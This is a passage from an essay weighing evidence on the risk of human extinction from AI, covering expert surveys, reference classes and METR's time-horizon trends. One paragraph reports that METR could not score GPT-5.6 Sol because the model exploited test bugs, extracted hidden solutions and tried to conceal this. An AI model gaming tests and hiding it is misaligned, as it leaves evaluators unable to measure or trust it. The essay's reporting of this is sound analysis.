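This counts against the extinction claim only if we assume that a claim is probably false when somebody profits from it, and that assumption is too strong. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, but the sensible response is to demand a trial rather than conclude that the drug is useless. The assumption would also cast doubt on the critics' claims, since a venture capitalist may profit from lighter regulation.

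The critics also disagree about the effects of doomsday talk. Sacks expects fear to produce regulation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argued that such talk encourages nations to race each other and weakens calls for regulation. Perhaps it does some of both, but examining motives can't show which effect is larger.

Motives do matter when the only evidence is someone's word. Outsiders can do little to check a laboratory's claim that its unreleased model is frighteningly powerful, so it is reasonable to discount the claim. There is less reason to discount tests by AISI, which doesn't sell models, or the warning from Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested.

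### Attention to present harms

The distraction argument is that talking about the scenarios leaves less attention and money for dealing with surveillance, biased decisions, disinformation and military targeting tools such as Lavender. It doesn't depend on the scenarios being false. El Louadi quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal app, as saying that nobody needs an AI that kills everyone in ten years to know that AI is already killing people.

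Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument so that they can test it. On their account, it begins with four supposed effects of talk about existential risk:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

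A further premise is that these effects distract people from present harms.

They find little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the dangers. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They accept that some distraction is possible. One of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and they chose which examples to include, so the examples cast doubt on the argument but don't refute it.

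In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

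That is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. It is less relevant to legislatures and funders, whose limits are more rigid. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass a limited number of laws a year and that academics can't study every risk at once. They accept some research on extinction but don't want to make it a global priority, and they compare the case for doing so to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty justifies acting on any probability, however small. They also note that societies spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes.

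Both comparisons assume that extinction from AI is very unlikely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a million from asteroids and comets and one in ten from unaligned AI. Anyone who accepts his figures can put AI first without relying on infinite penalties. But Ord's figure for AI is his own judgement, whereas astronomers can estimate the risk of an impact by counting craters and tracking asteroids. The dispute about priorities therefore still depends on how likely the catastrophe is, a question the distraction argument was supposed to avoid.

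Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. Richards and colleagues expect everyone to agree that autonomous AI should stay out of the nuclear chain of command. Other measures require a trade-off between the two. Limits on releasing models openly might make it harder for an uncontrollable AI to emerge, but they could also protect the largest companies from competition and make their systems harder for outsiders to examine.

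## What precedent can and cannot show

The likelihood of human extinction by AI partly determines how much money and freedom people should give up to prevent it. Insurers and safety engineers usually estimate risks from past cases, but there are no past cases of this one. People who estimate the probability anyway have used other kinds of cases, counted the years in which nothing happened, or asked experts.

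### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible if we also have some positive reason to think each step towards it could happen in the world as it is. It is probable if it is more likely than not. For example, it is plausible that a particular healthy driver will die in a crash next year, since other healthy drivers do every day, but it is very improbable.

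A scenario can support the claim that extinction is possible, and evidence about its steps can make the scenario plausible. RAND's team claimed only that extinction by pathogens was possible when it wrote that it could not rule it out. The viruses that AI designed to infect bacteria make one further step a little more plausible. But no scenario can show that extinction is probable, because that depends on everything else that might happen instead. Someone could write an equally detailed story in which the same AI systems fail or people switch them off, and readers could not tell from the two stories alone which was more likely.

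### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is a set of past cases that people use to estimate how likely a similar event is. If 300 of 10,000 similar drivers had an accident last year, an insurer can start from a 3% chance for a new customer and adjust it for age and type of car. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for 20 years, found that the best ones typically begin this way.

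In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried this for superhuman AI. He collected several reference classes and calculated what each would imply about extinction over 50 years:

| Reference class | What he counted | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species much more intelligent than earlier ones | Other species that died out | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinctions, of which there were none | 3.9% |
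| Consumer products | Serious defects | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, projected to one that kills eight billion people | 0.07% |
| Other supposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

Different ways of combining and interpreting the classes put the chance of extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

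Small choices within a reference class matter almost as much as the choice of class. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant case, a newly dominant species has a 50% chance of wiping out another. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused. With the same fossil evidence, averaging over all eight great ape species gives 6.25%, and averaging over some 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

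The figure for inventions has a similar weakness. Freitas-Groff used a standard formula that, after n inventions and no extinctions, estimates the chance that the next invention causes extinction as 0.5/(n + 1). This gives 0.61% for 81 inventions and 6.25% for seven. His own results range from 0.61% to 6.33%, so counting broad categories instead of individual inventions can raise the estimate tenfold. He acknowledges that the starting assumption heavily influences the result, since nobody has ever observed a human extinction.

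The top of Freitas-Groff's overall range is about 1,700 times the bottom. This spread mostly reflects disagreement about what AI resembles, so more data on mammoths or product recalls would not narrow it much. The true probability could also lie outside the range if none of the comparisons is apt. Critics call the exchange of rival comparisons "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes fit better than others, and that people can at least see which comparison they must accept to get a high or a low number. Most of his classes do not support a probability of extinction above 50%, so someone who is nearly certain of doom needs another argument. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion also needs one.

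### The case against using any number

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They reason that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, so if it relies on a forecaster's number, the forecaster has to be able to explain it. A forecaster could try to convince a sceptic by induction, deduction or judgement, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

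Induction means estimating from past cases, and its reliability depends on how closely those cases resemble the new one. It is very reliable for coin tosses and reliable enough for car insurance, where choosing different past data might change the estimate by 20%. It is less reliable for a country leaving the eurozone, which could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Extinction from AI resembles past events even less. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

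Deduction means calculating the chance of an event from a theory of how it happens. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can work out how often much larger ones should come. Data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on what governments do about them.

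That leaves judgement, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods, debated threats to humanity. The median chance given for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

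Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records don't show whose estimate of the risk of extinction to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The two would score almost equally well on a mixture of questions. They calculate that telling the two apart reliably would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

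This calculation proves less than it seems to, because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that are not rare. A test with only rare events would expose exaggerated forecasts much sooner. Someone who gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a 1% chance expects about ten of them to happen, and if none does, the forecasts were almost certainly too high. People can therefore measure skill at forecasting rare events, but Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that no one can measure whether that skill would carry over to extinction from AI.

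Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They grant that there are reasons estimates might be too low, but set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom.

### Uncertainty about safety

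Some forecasters have replied that calling a risk negligible is still a forecast, even without a number, and a vague one, because readers take such words to mean very different things. Numbers can also show where two people disagree. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 10%, and then a cyberattack that used AI cuts off America's electricity for a day. If the attack astonishes the first person, they might raise their estimate a thousandfold, while the second, who had expected something of the kind, barely changes theirs. They now know that their short-term expectations differed, and they can go on testing those.

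Defenders of forecasting also point to the war in Ukraine. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before it happened. Some commentators still insisted that Russia would not invade. But Russia had already seized part of Ukraine in 2014, and satellite images showed its troops gathering at the border, so forecasters had far more evidence than they have about extinction. The example therefore supports forecasting events that might lead up to a catastrophe better than it supports forecasting extinction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, so the two sides are fairly close on this point.

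A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a more damaging objection. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. The commenter asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter thinks governments should also want policies that would help if the risk is high.

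The objection is sound, because a government that can't treat 10% as an established fact can't treat 0.01% as one either. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about the burden of proof is therefore what separates them from those who want restrictions. The rule is a political principle, not evidence about AI, and governments don't apply it everywhere. For example, a company has to show that a new medicine or nuclear reactor is safe before it can sell the medicine or run the reactor.

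Deduction may also be more useful for estimating a range than a single figure. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive. AI might stop improving for technical reasons, people might ban dangerous research, powerful systems might have goals compatible with ours, or people might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals are not compatible. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 41%.

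Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, points out that this method overestimates the danger if the analyst overlooks a way to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems might stop one another from taking over. Adding up the ways AI could destroy humanity gives too low a total if the analyst overlooks one. He proposes using the first method for an upper bound and the second for a lower bound. This deals with overlooked scenarios, but each scenario's probability is still a matter of judgement, and a bad guess could make either bound too high or too low.

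### Years in which nothing happened

Critics often point out that AI has never caused a global catastrophe. How reassuring this is depends on how long AI has had the chance to cause one. Suppose that an event has the same chance p of happening every year and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without it is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound by asking how large p could be before a quiet run of that length had only a 5% chance:

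(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, which puts the upper bound on the yearly chance at 3/81, or about 3.7%. At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 50 years would be about 85%. The record is also compatible with a yearly chance of one in 10,000. It is strong evidence against a yearly chance as high as 10%, at which the probability of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years would have been only about one in 5,000.

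Real years are not equally dangerous or independent, because a crisis can raise the risk for months. Events in the years without war also give some evidence of how safe those years were. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 show that the danger was real and that people caught the errors.

The calculation gives almost no reassurance about AI, because ChatGPT came out only four years ago. The shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for so few years, but solving the equation exactly gives an upper bound of 53% a year. If AI had had a 50% chance of causing a global catastrophe each year, there would still have been a one in 16 chance of seeing none. Counting should not start in the 1950s, when researchers founded the field, even though that would give a much lower bound, because a program that played draughts could not have killed everyone. Those years are no more evidence about today's systems than the years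 before 1945 are about nuclear deterrence. This doesn't suggest that the chance really is 53%, since four years without a catastrophe fit a chance of zero even better.

A much longer record exists for natural dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below one in 87,000. They added that this limit does not apply to dangers our ancestors never faced.

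### A record that only survivors can keep

Even 200,000 years of human survival might mislead us about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be here to look at the record if humans had died out. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

If people had a 1% chance of dying out within a century on each of 1,000 safe planets, and a 50% chance on each of 1,000 dangerous ones, about 990 safe planets and 500 dangerous ones would still have people after a century. Historians on all of them could truthfully write that their species had never died out, but those on the dangerous planets would be wrong to feel safe.

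Survival is some evidence of safety, even though nobody could have observed anything else. Of the 1,490 planets with living historians, 990 are safe, so a historian who did not know which kind of planet she lived on could raise her estimate that it was safe from 50% to about 66%. The philosopher John Leslie makes a similar point with a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he has an excellent reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

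Philosophers still disagree about how much the effect matters. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that it leads people to underestimate the frequency of events that would have prevented humans from existing. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that there is no such bias. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought the effect was unlikely to change their result much.

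The dispute matters mainly for the general claim that humanity has always coped with new technologies in time, because people can make that claim only in a world where no technology has killed everyone. It has little effect on the nuclear example, since the survivors of a nuclear war would certainly remember it, or on AI, where four years is too short a record for a bias in it to matter. Accidents and attacks that left witnesses, including the small ones AI has already caused, are better evidence because the selection effect hardly distorts them.

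### Alarms that failed and dismissals that failed

Some past warnings were wrong and others were right, so the failures alone do not show that AI is safe, although many people argue that they do. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they did not. But doctors who warned that smoking caused cancer were right, as were scientists who warned that lead in petrol was poisoning people.

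People who cite a failed alarm have usually gone looking for one, which makes it slightly weaker evidence than a failed alarm drawn at random from all the alarms in history. Estimating a probability from past alarms would require a fair list of them and a count of how many came true. It would also require some way to treat warnings that didn't come true because people acted on them. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the worst never happened. Predictions that everyone would die by some past date have all been wrong, but nobody would be alive to count a correct one.

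People who fear AI have their own version of the argument. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard, who had read Wells's novel, thought of a chain reaction within about a day of reading a report of the speech. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has used this story to warn against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible.

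The Rutherford story has the same flaw as the one about starvation, since experts have also correctly called things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines. Rutherford's mistake is a good answer to someone who is absolutely certain that AI can't become dangerous, and Ehrlich's to someone just as certain that it will. Few people on either side are that certain, and neither story helps the rest estimate how likely the danger is.

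In 1942, physicists on the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated whether the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, and found that it would, without relying on how earlier alarms had turned out. They could deduce the outcome of an unprecedented event because they understood the physics, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to do the same.

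### Asking experts

Without past cases or a theory, researchers have asked experts what they think. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the answers of the 1,321 people who received this wording. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). Saeri and colleagues put a very different question to their 272 experts in late 2025.

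| When | Who answered | What the question covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
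| Late 2025 | Specialists in AI risk | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030, for each of 24 risks | 10% or more for 18 of the 24 |

The researchers' median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but their mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few change their minds. The later survey is better evidence that serious concern is common. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

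Only 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, although their question was also worded slightly differently. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks its sample included too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

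The researchers' answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2024 they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The two events differ slightly, but not enough to explain a gap of 56 years. Because the answers changed this much between two descriptions of nearly the same thing, the researchers' estimates of extinction risk deserve a wide margin of error. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can put a 10% chance on extinction and still worry more about disinformation this year.

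Saeri and colleagues' experts, who used a low threshold for a catastrophe, gave much higher figures than the 2022 tournament. Their highest, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, and they expected practical precautions to reduce it to 12%. The tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people or more, and its forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The groups differed too, but the threshold probably explains much of the gap. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their panel consisted of risk specialists with no forecasting record, and that its members disagreed most about the worst outcomes.

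Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the periods and conditions differ, someone could agree with all three without contradiction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in a BBC interview. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

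*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the responses of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the latest median among human researchers, but it is hardly independent evidence, because the models were trained on human writing, very likely including earlier surveys.

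## Judging plausibility by extrapolating trends

People who think AI could end humanity, although nothing like it has happened, often argue as follows:

- AI systems' abilities have grown along a curve that researchers can measure.
- Nothing we know of will stop this growth soon.
- Further along the curve, AI systems will be able to do what the extinction scenarios require.
- The scenarios are therefore plausible, even without a precedent.

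People can estimate the effects of something that has never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet who wrote that people take the largest river they have seen for the largest there is. They point out that the US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The request specified where the dust would land, and insurers know what the buildings there are worth. Such an estimate can be quite good if people have measured most of what it depends on. For AI, they have measured some of the relevant factors closely and others not at all.

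### Straight lines on a graph

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. In its first part, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argues that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He writes that this doesn't require believing in science fiction and "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

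His lines show how much computing goes into training. Companies had increased the computing power behind their leading models about threefold a year. Better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result at about the same rate, so the combined effect was like increasing computing power about tenfold a year. He also includes "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious handicaps, for example by giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step. He compares the progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student, and expects another jump of that size by the end of 2027.

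This part of the forecast is a judgement, because nobody has measured the distance between a preschooler and a high-school student the way people can count chips and hours. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that the forecast rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. *Retrospective Book Review*, written after more than a third of Aschenbrenner's timeline had passed, is more favourable and says his advice to trust the trendlines has a remarkable record.

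Aschenbrenner was forecasting an artificial researcher, and showing that such a system could be dangerous takes a further argument. Grey and Segerie argue that the growth in computing and data that makes models better at useful work might also make them better at deceiving people or copying themselves, since a system that writes better code might write code to replicate itself. This is reasonable, but it concerns only what a system could do.

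### How to measure a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, replaced the school comparison with a measurable quantity, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

To find it, METR pays professionals to do tasks against the clock, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has a model try each task several times and fits this curve to the results:

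p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which the formula gives a success chance of one half.

METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which can be roughly estimated from just two models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon grew 91-fold in 32 months, which is about 6.5 doublings, or one every five months or so. When METR fits a line to all the leading models since 2023, it gets a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months.

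### A worked projection

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives three doubling times, depending on where the series begins. To project from Claude Opus 4.5, one multiplies 320 minutes by 2^(n/d), where n is the number of days ahead and d is the doubling time:

| Series begins | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
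| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

After two years, the slowest projection is less than two weeks of full-time work and the fastest is nearly ten months. Both use the same measurements and differ only in how far back the trend line starts.

The starting point is uncertain as well. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Extrapolations to November 2026 therefore range from 10 hours, using the low end and the slowest growth, to 211 hours, using the high end and the fastest growth. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a researcher on the original paper writes that they have no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

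### What later models scored

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, when the three trend lines gave roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours. But Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the model's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so he thinks the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, when the fastest line had reached about 15 hours, and METR put its horizon at 16 hours or more.

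METR then got almost no usable result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested. It exploited bugs in the tests, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, its time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts the cheating. METR considered neither number reliable.

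The results also depend on statistical choices. In March METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that treating Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes lowers its horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though that change improves its record. This happens because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers the horizon to about 7 hours.

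The most serious limit is the shortage of long tasks. Of METR's roughly 230 tasks, only five would take a person 16 hours or more, and none would take over 30. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. All three projections for November 2026 are above 16 hours, so these tasks could not have shown which one was right. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated that the best models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, close to the middle projection. However, he converted this figure from another index of AI ability, so it is also an extrapolation.

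None of this makes the long rise doubtful, because an error of a factor of two or three in each measurement could not produce a 91-fold increase. But the evidence is weak for the recent part of the curve, which matters most for a forecast. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks would take a person one to four hours, the range the leading models of 2025 had reached, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could therefore raise its models' scores by training them on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. In the enlarged task set of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

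The curve also describes a narrow kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. This matters because most routes to extinction involve laboratories, factories or weapons.

### The forecasters' record

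Defenders of extrapolation point out that people who doubted the trends have often been wrong. In 2021, when researchers released MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, the best models solved about 5%. That August, professional forecasters predicted how well models would do by June 2022. The best model scored about 50% by then, far above the top of their predicted range. By 2024, models solved more than 90%.

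Biology experts made a similar mistake. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most of them expected that no AI model would match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but one already had. In 2026 the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

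Even specialists in measuring AI have made forecasts that were too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that forecasts made in January 2026 felt much too conservative a month later. The long-run trend had implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Claude Opus 4.6 made much of that progress within weeks.

Some famous predictions have also overestimated AI progress. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes.

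These cases are not a random sample, but they suggest that people underestimate how fast AI will improve on a test and overestimate how soon the improvement will change the world. If so, the forecasters' record is stronger evidence that AI's abilities will keep growing than that catastrophe will follow. The biology experts had to use their judgement to estimate how much greater ability would raise the risk. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI passed the test sooner than they predicted, but nobody can yet say whether they were right about the risk.

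### Limits to growth

Aschenbrenner himself wrote that companies were running out of text to train models on, and that without something new, progress would level off. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a large public archive of the internet held only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Models can learn from the same text more than once, but after about 16 repetitions they gain almost nothing.

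Companies did find a new use for an older method, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers, so they need less text written by people. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, but predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027. A company that uses 1% of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that share a hundredfold without buying more chips, but once it uses half, it can only double it. On this account, the 89-day doubling time reflects a temporary boost, and extending it for years would overestimate growth.

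Newer evidence points the other way. METR spent nearly three months at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 with access to internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, also with great uncertainty. Staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because they had answered casually and faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* interprets the findings as a sign that AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself.

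METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

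Past data cannot show how a trend will continue. Many kinds of growth follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, as the clock speeds of computer processors did. METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Growth could also become faster than exponential. A system that could do any task a person can would have an infinite time horizon, which growth with a fixed doubling time would never reach. The AI Futures Project's model has a setting for how quickly growth speeds up, and changing that setting alone can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

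The claim that nothing will stop the growth is therefore fairly well supported for about a year. Whether the growth will continue for a decade is mostly a guess, partly because people may decide to stop it.

### Success half the time

An AI system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it can't be relied on to do a day's work. Its 80% horizon can be much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Taken literally, the same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR would not accept that number, because it thinks measuring such high reliability would take around 300 very varied tasks of each length.

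A long plan depends heavily on the reliability of each step. If a plan has ten independent steps and an AI system has a 50% chance of completing each one, the plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step, it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 99%, about 90%.

A system can be much less reliable if it can try again. For example, someone who attacks a thousand companies needs only a few successes. But retrying does not help with tasks that a system always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An AI that has to hide its intentions may also get only one attempt.

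Defenders can fairly answer that the same trend should lead to high reliability later. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects horizons at higher reliability levels to do the same. By early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. Low reliability is therefore a good reason to expect the scenarios to become feasible later than a 50% horizon would suggest, but not much reason to think they never will.

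### From tests to real work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the charts mislead people about what AI can do now. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that models could complete real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Estimates from benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

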